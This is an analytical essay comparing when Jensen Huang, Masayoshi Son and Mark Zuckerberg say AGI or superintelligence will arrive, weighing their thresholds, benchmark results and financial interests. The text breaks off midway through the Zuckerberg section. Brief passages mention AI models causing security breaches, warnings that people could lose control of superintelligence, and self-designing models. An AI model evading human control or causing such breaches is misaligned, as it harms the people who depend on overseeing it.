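# When AGI will arrive, according to Jensen Huang, Masayoshi Son, Mark Zuckerberg and Mustafa Suleyman

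## What AGI means, and Jensen Huang's claim that AI would pass every test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks. Most researchers treat the two as separate milestones, though public discussion often blurs them. There is no agreed test for AGI.

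Four technology executives have made widely reported statements about when one or the other will arrive. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train and run their models, and led it until November 2026. Masayoshi Son heads SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, heads Microsoft's AI division. People listen to them partly because they see the industry from the inside and partly because they direct enormous sums of money, which is also a reason to treat their statements with caution.

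Any claim about when AGI will arrive has four things to identify. The *threshold* is the result that would count as arrival. The *implied date* is the year of the statement plus the number of years stated, so "five years" in 2024 means 2029. The *reason* is the speaker's stated basis for the forecast, and the *stake* is what the speaker's company gains if people believe it. Most of the confusion comes from the threshold, because two people can both predict AGI by 2030 and have quite different machines in mind.

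The term AGI has been loosely defined from the start, and a system could easily meet one definition without meeting another. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, on systems that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently a few years after Gubrud, for a book by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's definition required a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding but did not say how much was reasonable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later defined AGI in its charter as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

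### Five years, under three definitions

Huang's early forecasts dealt with the loose meaning of "AGI" by defining it as a set of tests. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked whether he expected AGI within ten years. Huang said yes, depending on the definition, and Business Insider reported that he put it within five, which implies a date of 2028. He defined AGI as software that could take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and produce results "fairly competitive to a normal human". That wording comes from a syndicated report, the Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*, in which Huang also conceded that AI "can't reason yet" and declined to guess when it would.

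At an economic forum at Stanford University on 1 March 2024, Huang set a much higher threshold for AGI: "every single test that you can possibly imagine". Someone would list the tests and give them to the computer science industry, and he guessed that in five years "we'll do well on every single one". That implies 2029, or March 2029 if the five years are counted exactly. TechCentral, which carried the Reuters report of the talk, noted that AI at the time could pass bar exams but struggled with specialised medical tests such as gastroenterology.

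Huang's five-year estimate applied only to AGI defined as passing tests. In the same answer, he said AGI might be much further off under other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how human minds work and engineers need a defined goal. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, published by the forum's host, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), quotes him as saying, "you need to know what the definition of success is."

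Huang based his prediction mostly on computing power, which he expected to improve a millionfold over ten years. That works out at roughly fourfold a year, or a thousandfold by the five-year mark. He also expected systems to generate their own training data and to think for longer before answering. The expectation about longer thinking has held up well, as models that do this became standard within about a year of the talk.

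Later in March, at Nvidia's developer conference GTC, Huang gave reporters a third version. Gülen (2024), in *NVIDIA's Huang outlines the path to AGI, points 5 years away*, quotes him describing a specific set of tests on which software does very well, or "maybe 8% better than most people". Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* lists examples: maths, reading comprehension, logic, economics and pre-medical exams, the bar, and standardised admission tests for American universities and business schools. According to Maruccia, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence*, Huang wanted the field to agree on such a definition, and he would not say when, or whether, human-like reasoning would come.

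If most people score 70 out of 100 on an exam, scoring 8% better than most people means getting about 76, which is respectable but unexceptional. "Most people" is also ambiguous. On a bar exam, it could mean most law graduates or most adults, who would do terribly. The Stanford version is the strictest of the three because AI would fall short if it failed a single test on the list. Huang's forecast stayed at five years across the four months in which he gave these three standards.

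### What a test can settle

Despite that vagueness, these forecasts are better than most in one respect, because they can be publicly shown to be wrong. Anyone with a list of exams, a pass mark, a group of people for comparison and a deadline can grade such a forecast without settling what intelligence is. Nobody can do that with Goertzel's "reasonable degree". Huang gave a firm deadline but was less precise about the rest ("do well" is not a pass mark). Even so, a fair-minded reader can fill in the gaps and get an answer.

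But exams measure a fairly narrow part of what people do. An exam question is short, the problem is already defined, and there is usually a known right answer. Exams also leave out abilities that every human candidate is assumed to have. A bar exam doesn't test whether the candidate will remember a client's instructions next month or get better at the job after a year, since any lawyer can do both. These have been among the weak points of AI systems. A high mark on a human exam is therefore evidence of a narrower range of abilities in a machine than in a person.

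Huang has made a similar point about radiology. In a 2026 interview, he said that computer vision became superhuman around 2019 or 2020, that AI now drives every radiology software package, and that the number of radiologists still grew. He argued that reading scans is a task within the job, whose purpose is to diagnose disease and help patients. This good argument applies equally to his own 2024 threshold.

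### The March 2029 deadline, judged in December 2026

Huang's deadline is a little over two years away, but there is already enough evidence to judge his claim provisionally. That judgment depends a lot on which tests are included.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets problems for the strongest school-age mathematicians in the world. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks on the 2026 papers. Seven of the 666 human contestants, about 1%, also got full marks, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026). The ICPC is the top university programming contest. In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's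 top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025).

These two contests don't cover every possible test, but they are much harder than the bar exams and admissions tests that Huang named at GTC, so there are probably few written professional exams that AI still can't pass. On this reading, his prediction came true more than two years early.

Results on paid work are different. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, on real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for work that falls short. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable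 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The best reported agent still falls below the professional on nearly six projects in ten. That somewhat overstates the gap, because a second freelancer of equal skill would presumably match or beat the first on only half the projects, or slightly more with ties. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in mid-2028, before Huang's deadline. But two points are too few for a reliable forecast, and the last remaining projects are likely to be the hard ones.

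If Huang's "every single test" is taken literally, it includes the index, and his forecast is unmet but well within reach. The examples he gave suggest a narrower set of tests that excludes the index, in which case the forecast has virtually come true. The second reading seems fairer to him, but it also means that his threshold was much easier than "AGI" suggests, since AI could meet it while still failing most of a sample of ordinary freelance jobs.

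### A billion-dollar company, for a while

In 2026 Huang moved from forecasting AGI to announcing it, and the threshold changed on the way. The interviewer Lex Fridman supplied the new one on his podcast in March. He asked how long it would be before an AI system could do Huang's job, in the sense of starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and offered five, ten, fifteen or twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI." (Money-making thresholds were not new. Suleyman had proposed one of his own some years before.)

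Huang then narrowed the claim considerably. Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, and Huang said it was possible, because "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever." His example was an agent that builds a little app, which a few billion people use for 50 cents each and which goes out of business shortly afterwards. Two billion users at 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars, at least in revenue. He was talking about agents from OpenClaw, a popular agent program that can run on models from several companies. He argued that many websites of the early internet boom were no more sophisticated than what such an agent could generate, and that he couldn't have predicted which of those would succeed either.

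Huang argued that an AI could build a billion-dollar company, but he named none that had, so "achieved" seems the wrong word. Viral hits also involve a great deal of luck. If millions of people set agents to work on little apps and one app takes off, the winning agent need not be more capable than the ones that failed. Running a company for years would be better evidence, because luck tends to even out, but Huang removed that requirement from the threshold. Soon afterwards he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". By his own account, then, no AI could do his job, which is what Fridman had first asked about.

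### How researchers would measure it

Kahn compared the March claim with three pieces of research, all of which set a different threshold for AGI. The most useful is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework*, which Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, had published only days before the podcast came out. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. An evaluator tests an AI system on each faculty and gives the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, the system must reach at least the median human score on all ten.

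Under DeepMind's "all ten" rule, a system that beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 40% of them on the tenth is not AGI. The rule matters because the DeepMind researchers describe current models as "jagged", meaning they are ahead of most people at mathematics or factual recall but well behind average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories or reading a social situation. If the scores were averaged, excellent mathematics could make up for a bad memory. The rule is quite close to what Huang said at Stanford, where one failure was also enough, but the researchers specify what he did not, including who goes into the comparison, what the pass mark is and which abilities the tests must cover. The tests are unfinished, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for outside researchers to build better ones for the five faculties where existing benchmarks are weakest.

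A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had already scored AI models against a well-educated adult. They also used ten domains, drawn from a well-established psychological model of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest of the models they tested, at 57%. The third piece of research is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the machine learning researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Earlier versions used static puzzles with coloured grids. In this one, an agent enters an unfamiliar environment and has to work out its own goals and keep learning over many steps.

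This counts quite heavily against Huang's statement that "we've achieved AGI", at least as of March 2026. It doesn't count much against him if AGI is defined by the threshold that Fridman offered, since none of the three tests whether an AI can make a billion dollars. GPT-5's 57% is also weak evidence about the systems of December 2026, because the model was seven months old when Huang spoke and is now several releases behind. DeepMind's rule should stay useful for longer, because anyone can apply it to next year's models.

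### "Senseless" in August, "arrived" in September

Huang next discussed AGI with investors on Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026, when the analyst Ben Reitzes asked how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for the company's products. Huang said demand would rise further. According to the transcript, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said that agents already improve themselves in a coarse way, by reviewing each piece of work and updating a file of written instructions for the next one. He concluded that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", but called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said what mattered was that AI did useful work and made a profit, and that more computing power would bring more profit.

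The qualifier "for many tasks" leaves out the generality in artificial general intelligence, since software has beaten people at many tasks for decades. Huang's dismissal of milestones is easier to defend. TechRadar's opinion piece *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* partly agreed with it, arguing that how people use today's imperfect AI matters far more than whether it qualifies as intelligent. But Huang did not hold that view for long. On 6 September, eleven days after the call, he responded to OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra by posting that AGI had arrived. The declaration came with hardware figures: OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (Revell, 2026).

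He repeated the claim that month at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and this time offered a loose definition. According to *黄仁勋发声*, a Chinese-language account by 龙, he agreed that the AGI moment had come and then turned to self-driving cars. He said he needs the car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that within that narrow field it is superintelligent, with a tenth of the human accident rate. Even if that figure is right, superintelligence usually means exceeding people at nearly everything. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and hardly anyone called it superintelligent, because it could do nothing else.

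### The seller of the chips

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* raises the obvious objection that Huang was selling the hardware. Data centers brought in $89.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter it reported in August, according to Estrada (2026). On the earnings call, Huang said an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the same AI, so a customer who believes that capable agents have arrived has reason to buy many more chips. Nvidia also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (SoftBank, too, has invested in OpenAI), and Huang told analysts that his only regret was not investing "more and sooner". GPT-6 Astra, which he praised, was built on Nvidia's chips by a customer that Nvidia partly owned.

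Motive doesn't decide whether a claim is true, and if a claim has a stated test, we can check it without guessing at the motive. Nvidia already had more than 80% of the market for AI chips in early 2024 and plenty to gain from excitement, but anyone can check Huang's Stanford forecast against exam results, and it does well. Huang also said things that day that a pure salesman would have left out, such as that AGI might be far off under other definitions and that better chips would limit the number the world needed.

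That defence covers the 2024 statements much better than the 2026 ones. TechSpot reports no test alongside the September declaration, only the processor counts, and describes Astra's results as near-perfect on several benchmarks but behind Anthropic's Claude in other areas. Anthropic's November table gives GPT-6 Astra about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so has an interest in that number, but the index has a published scoring method and others can rerun it. The September post gives readers no threshold to check, so they have little to go on except the speaker's judgement and considerable interests.

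Huang will not be running Nvidia when his deadline arrives. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

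## Masayoshi Son's forecasts of superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank in 1981 and still runs it, has changed both his dates and his definitions, whereas Huang changed his definition of AGI but kept his estimate at five years. Since 2023, Son has talked more about superintelligence than about AGI. In 2017 he expected computers to overtake people by 2047, and by 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2028.

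### Thirty years, then twenty, then ten

Son gave the 30-year forecast in February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Reports differ on how intelligent he said the machines would be. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) gives an IQ 1,000 times the average person's. But The Japan Times (2017) reports a single chip with an IQ of 10,000, and Architosh (2017) quotes Son asking what to call someone with "10,000 IQ". Total Telecom (2017) adds that he compared this with a human average of 100. An IQ of 10,000 would be 100 times that average, so the figure of 1,000 times is probably a slip.

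In 2017, Son based his forecast on the expectation that by 2018 processors would have more transistors than the brain has neurons (30 billion, by his count). He said the growth of computing power was also "why I acquired ARM", the British chip designer that SoftBank had bought the year before. Counting parts is a poor way to compare a chip with a brain, since a transistor is a simple switch and a neuron has thousands of connections. Son evidently didn't expect chips to match people in 2018.

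At SoftBank's corporate conference in October 2023, Son forecast AGI within ten years (2033) and ASI in 20 (2043), according to Reuters. He described AGI as ten times more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and ASI as 10,000 times more intelligent than humans. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*, reports that AI ten times more intelligent than humanity would arrive by 2030. Son said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, but Elon Musk had already warned that AI "vastly smarter" than any human could arrive as early as 2025, and Huang gave his own five-year estimate the following month.

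Son's two definitions are inconsistent. If intelligence can be added up at all, an AGI ten times as intelligent as all eight billion people combined would have the intelligence of 80 billion people. An ASI 10,000 times as intelligent as one person, arriving a decade later, would be one eight-millionth as intelligent as that AGI. Son presumably meant 10,000 times as intelligent as everyone combined, but a year later, in Riyadh, he compared ASI with a single human brain, according to Reuters' *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024).

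At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, Son brought both dates forward. Quartz reported that he put AGI three to five years away (2027 to 2029) and ASI a decade away (2034). He now described AGI as only one to ten times smarter than humans. In his letter to shareholders dated the same day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), he gave a looser date for AGI, "less than ten years", and said it would be only as great as a human genius. He expected ASI to come from a network of AGI models pushing one another to evolve. In eight months, Son had moved his AGI date four to six years earlier, but he had also lowered the bar from ten times the intelligence of all humanity to at most ten times that of one person, so it's hard to call the new forecast more optimistic.

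In his Riyadh speech in October 2024, Son kept his date for ASI almost unchanged at 2035. Wallstreetcn (2024) reports that he said it would require 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion. His date for AGI kept moving. According to BGR, in late 2024 he predicted AGI within two or three years, then said in February 2025 that it "would come much earlier". Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025) reported his new estimate as much sooner than two years, with large Japanese corporations getting it first. He was announcing a joint venture with OpenAI to sell AI to those corporations.

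The deadline for that forecast is February 2027. It has not clearly been met, given AI agents' current performance on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But Son may well consider it met, since he said in 2026 that ChatGPT had already surpassed AGI on many subjects, according to a profile by CEO Interviews.

In June 2025, Son told shareholders that SoftBank's target was to lead the ASI era within ten years. Tomás (2025) reported in *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era* that Son expected a "winner takes all" market. The target assumes that ASI will exist by 2035 but does not specify how much earlier it might arrive.

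### Two years, and what Son says he really thought

Son gave CNBC a much shorter timeline for superintelligence in June 2026, saying, "Now, I say it's coming in the next two years," Quartz reported. He also said that when he gave the ten-year figure in 2024, he had privately expected four. Fanatical Futurist's *AI is designing OpenAI's next AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "trying to be conservative because people get shocked."

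| Date of statement | What would arrive | Years stated | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Computers smarter than people, with an IQ of 10,000 | 30 | 2047 |
| October 2023 | ASI, 10,000 times human intelligence | 20 | 2043 |
| June 2024 | ASI, 10,000 times human intelligence | 10 | 2034 |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence, with AI perhaps 10 times smarter than average people in 70–80% of subjects | 2 | 2028 |

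The six-year jump in the last step of the table may reflect a change only in what Son was willing to say. By his account, he privately thought in 2024 that superintelligence was four years away, which gives 2028, the same year as his 2026 forecast of two years. Nobody can check what he thought in 2024, but his letter to shareholders that June presented "about ten years" as "my view". His account gives no good reason to trust the new forecast, because either he gave his own investors a date more than twice as distant as the one he believed, or he now misremembers having expected superintelligence sooner than he did.

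Son's threshold for superintelligence moved as well. In the CEO Interviews profile, he still defines ASI as 10,000 times smarter than humans. But he also told CNBC that over the next couple of years he expected AI to be smarter than people in 70% to 80% of subjects and, in those, maybe ten times smarter than average people. Ten times is a thousandth of his own threshold, and people would still be ahead or level in at least a fifth of subjects, which is too many for superintelligence in the usual sense. The forecast closely resembles the AGI he described in 2024, which he expected between 2027 and 2029. On this reading, Son has made roughly the same forecast for two years but now calls it superintelligence.

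His long-range plans also fit the weaker machine better. Son's 2026 letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, sets a goal of raising SoftBank's net asset value (the value of its holdings minus its debts) from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, about a 13.5-fold increase in 16 years. By his own figures, the value grew 15-fold in the 16 years to 2010 and 25-fold in the 16 years to 2026. He seems to expect SoftBank to grow more slowly in the superintelligence era than it did in either earlier period.

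### The model that designs its successor

Son gave the two-year date because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and some of the company's engineers had told him that "a model is designing" a future model. He expected the same to happen at other developers, until human engineers were no longer smart enough to do the work. Each model would then generate the next, and the result would be "exponentially smarter than all of us". Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Zuckerberg has also pointed to self-improving systems.

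OpenAI's public statements are more modest. Its spokesperson wouldn't discuss unreleased models and referred CNBC to work already announced. In February 2026 OpenAI had called its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex the "first model that was instrumental in creating itself", meaning that the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This is valuable engineering work, but a person who did it would not usually be credited with designing the model. OpenAI went a little further in a June paper, reporting "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems.

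That same month, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It said it had not reached that point, even though its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. An AI can write most of the code while people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. Son could still be right, because he was talking about an unreleased model and OpenAI's February statement was about an earlier one. But his evidence is a second-hand report of private conversations, from a large shareholder in OpenAI.

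Even if Son is right about self-designing models, improvement would be exponential only if each model improved its successor by at least the same proportion as before and nothing else slowed the process. Computers have helped to design faster computers for decades, but people still had to build the factories. In Riyadh in 2024, Son said ASI would need 400 gigawatts. The two data centers he described in his 2026 letter, in Ohio and France, have a combined planned capacity of 15 gigawatts, less than 4% of that. His 2028 forecast looks very unlikely unless self-designing models have removed the power requirement, and he would need to explain how they had.

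### Ten thousand times smarter than what?

The multiple of 10,000 has been the most stable part of Son's forecasts since 2023, but it has no clear meaning. The obvious way to interpret it is through IQ, which Son used when he introduced the number.

But IQ is a ranking. Test designers give the same questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order and convert each position into a score, with 100 as the average and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. A person with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of others. That doesn't make them 30% more intelligent than average, because the scale has no true zero, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. An IQ of 200 would be a rank of roughly one in 75 billion, which is about nine times the number of people alive. No population could be large enough to give someone an IQ of 10,000, so "100 times the average" was meaningless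 in 2017, and larger multiples are meaningless too.

Son could pick another quantity, such as speed. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. That is a definite claim, although thinking faster doesn't necessarily mean thinking well. In his 2024 letter, he also suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Anyone could check that against accident statistics, but the result would depend on brakes, roads and regulators as well as on intelligence.

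Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank's Japanese telecoms business, came close to conceding the difficulty when he predicted a world in which people can't measure intelligence "with known methods" (SoftBank, 2024). In that case nobody could tell a machine 10,000 times smarter than humanity from one 1,000 times smarter, so nobody could test whether a machine had reached Son's threshold.

Son has compared people to goldfish in two ways. In 2023 the goldfish were people who refused to use AI, compared with people who did. By December 2025 they were everyone. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could win Nobel Prize* (2025) quotes him as saying that superintelligence could surpass humans so far that "we become fish". The later version conveys a difference in kind, which a multiple of human intelligence can't. A goldfish can't follow its owner's plans, however long it watches, and has no say in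 them. But the image provides no measurement or date, and it is less comforting than Son intends. Digital Watch's *Son warns of vast AI leap as SoftBank outlines future risks* reports that he told South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, that AI might relate to people as people do to pets, and that it would be no physical threat because it has no biological needs. An AI without those needs could still harm people while pursuing other goals, just as people who drain a pond to build on it kill the fish without wanting to eat them. Lee admitted to feeling uneasy, which seems reasonable.

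### SoftBank's money in OpenAI

SoftBank has now put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company. It paid the last $30 billion in three installments of $10 billion, in April, July and October 2026, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's November results. Much of the money was borrowed. SoftBank first arranged a short-term bridge loan of $40 billion to cover the gap until it found longer-term funds, and the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank's credit. The final $10 billion came from the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record, according to Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be* (2026). SoftBank has since repaid the bridge loan.

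SoftBank's 13% stake is worth what it paid, before interest on the debt, if OpenAI is worth about $497 billion. Son told CNBC that the exposure was not significant and that Arm carried more weight, as Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son* reported. He has a point, since the stake at cost is about a seventh of the net asset value he reported in June. But Arm's value also depends heavily on demand for AI, as does that of the data centers and robot makers SoftBank is buying. Lenders will be more willing to finance all this if they expect superintelligence in 2028 than if they expect it in 2047. Son may be investing because of his forecast, though, rather than forecasting to attract lenders, and he probably believes some version of it given how much he has bet.

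Critics call the AI boom a bubble. SoftBank has already been through the dot-com bubble, and The Next Web's *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'* (2026) reports that its shares fell roughly 90% within a year of the peak in February 2000. Son has mostly responded to the critics with indignation. In June he told shareholders that such talk was "blasphemy against AI", in the wording of AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026), and in July he called the bubble question absurd.

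Son argued in his 2026 letter that people doubted the early internet too, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft went on to reshape whole industries. This is true, but it doesn't answer the critics. SoftBank's shareholders still lost most of their money on the internet because they had paid too much too early. Even if Son is right about superintelligence, he could be wrong about the price of OpenAI.

Son's sums are also loose. *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Son did not explain how he reached the $5 trillion, but called it a "rounding error" if AI makes up 20% of the world economy by then. He puts that 20% at $46 trillion, so $5 trillion would be about 11% of all AI revenue. Investors have become warier. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reported that SoftBank lost about $7 billion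 from July to September and that its shares fell by about a third over the year.

### "Super dangerous"

On 4 October 2026, three days after SoftBank's last payment to OpenAI, Son told an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He said countries had to build trust and work together to control it, and could no longer let "human fight against human". The remark followed months of security breaches by AI models. Bloomberg called it uncharacteristic, though Son had said in 2017 that AI would be a risk "if we misuse it", and in Riyadh in 2024 that superintelligence would be very dangerous without regulation.

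In 2017 and again in Kyoto, Son said the danger came from the people who use the machine. In June, Anthropic warned that people could lose control of it, and said that a coordinated slowdown would probably be good. Son's own forecast makes that worry hard to dismiss, because he expects models that human engineers are not smart enough to design, and it is unclear how governments would keep control of such a system even if they trusted one another completely. He has continued to argue for speed. In June he told shareholders that "the next few years will be far more important" in the battle for AI than what might happen in a decade, according to Fortune (2026). In the Kyoto speech, he predicted that AI programs would be ready in 2027 to start helping robots act in the physical world, according to 卜's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*.

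## Mark Zuckerberg on general intelligence and superintelligence at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg began with a goal but no date, unlike Huang and Son, who both began with a number of years. In January 2024 he said Meta would build general intelligence. By July 2025 the goal had become superintelligence, and he talked about a timescale of two to three years. Many of his statements since then have accompanied plans to spend heavily on data centers, and that spending could make sense even if his dates are wrong.

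### A goal without a date

On 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was bringing together its AI research laboratory and its AI product team. He said the next generation of services "requires building full general intelligence", which would take advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory. Nover's *Why Meta opened up* quotes his promise to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available. Open source here means that anyone can download, run and change the model.

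Zuckerberg gave no date for general intelligence and no clear definition of it. "I don't have a one-sentence, pithy definition," he told The Verge, according to Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024). He considered breadth important, since intelligence includes many capabilities, such as reasoning and intuition. He also expected general intelligence to arrive gradually, and wasn't sure that any specific threshold would "feel that profound". He may be right about that, but his prediction can't be checked without a date or a clear definition.

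He was much more exact about computing power. He said that by the end of 2024 Meta would have 350,000 H100s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the equivalent of 600,000 counting its other chips. In *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, Kahn (2024) argues that he gave these numbers to attract researchers, who need scarce chips to do their work. Zuckerberg more or less agreed, telling The Verge that "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". Meta was at some disadvantage in recruiting them because Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of AI until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble".

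Later in 2024, Zuckerberg was still making fun of grander ambitions. The technology writer Siegler quotes him as saying that other AI laboratories "kind of think they're creating God or something". He thought people would use many different AIs, just as they use many apps.

### "In sight"

By mid-2025, Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed, and the company had repeatedly delayed the largest of them. Unlike its rivals, it had no model that reasoned at length before answering. On 30 June, Zuckerberg put the company's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He told staff in a memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight." To lead the division he hired Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in a deal that included a $14.3 billion investment in Scale. He also named 11 researchers he had hired,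 mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

In the same memo, Zuckerberg hoped to "get to the frontier in the next year or so", which implies that Meta was still behind the best existing models when he said superintelligence was coming into sight. He could still have been right about the field, since he could see what his rivals had released, but Meta's own systems were a weak basis for a forecast.

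Two weeks later, according to Shein (2025) in *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, he told The Information that Meta should "bet and act as if it's going to be ready" in two to three years, which implies 2027 or 2028. This is a rule for planning and doesn't quite amount to a prediction, because it can make sense to prepare for something that probably won't happen.

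On 30 July, Zuckerberg published a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable", and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He didn't say when it would arrive. The nearest he came to a date was to call the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for whether superintelligence would empower individuals or replace "large swaths of society". Personal superintelligence is his term for giving it to each person to pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who wanted to use it to automate all valuable work. (Suleyman has his own variant at Microsoft, humanist superintelligence.)

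In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Karpf (2025) complained that the letter took 616 words "to say almost nothing at all" and that "superintelligence" was just a rebrand of AGI. The first complaint is mostly fair, but the second is less so, because Zuckerberg told investors on the same day as the letter that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Taken literally, this is one of the strictest thresholds any of the four executives has set, since a system that surpassed humans in all but one ability would not qualify.

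In the letter, Zuckerberg also retreated from his promise of January 2024, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to*, described this as a shift. Zuckerberg told investors that his thinking hadn't "particularly changed", as Meta had always kept some models to itself. In 2024 he had left himself room to change course, telling The Verge that nobody wants to be "locked into doing something because you said you would".

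### What was improving what

On an investor call the same day as his letter, Zuckerberg gave an example of a system improving itself, which the letter had not included. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), teams had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that could help improve the Facebook algorithm. He called this "fairly profound" but said it was happening "in low volume".

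This result is useful, but it isn't the kind of self-improvement that would lead to superintelligence. Llama 4 was helping to improve the separate system that chooses which posts people see, whereas Son says an OpenAI model is designing its own successor. Facebook's algorithm is also unusually easy for an agent to work on, because Meta can try a change on some users and measure whether they spend more time on the app. Research on new kinds of AI model rarely offers such a quick and clear measure of success.

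Zuckerberg also gave a theoretical reason to expect self-improvement. He argued that a model can't become "fundamentally smarter than people" by learning only from people, so developers need a way for it to improve itself. Game-playing programs partly support his argument, since they surpassed the best human Go players by playing millions of games against themselves. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, unlike most of the goals in Zuckerberg's letter, such as being a better friend.

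### The mid-level engineer

On the July call, Zuckerberg also argued that "the fastest assumptions" about AI had been the most accurate at each step so far. One of his own fast assumptions had a deadline, which makes it a good test of that claim.

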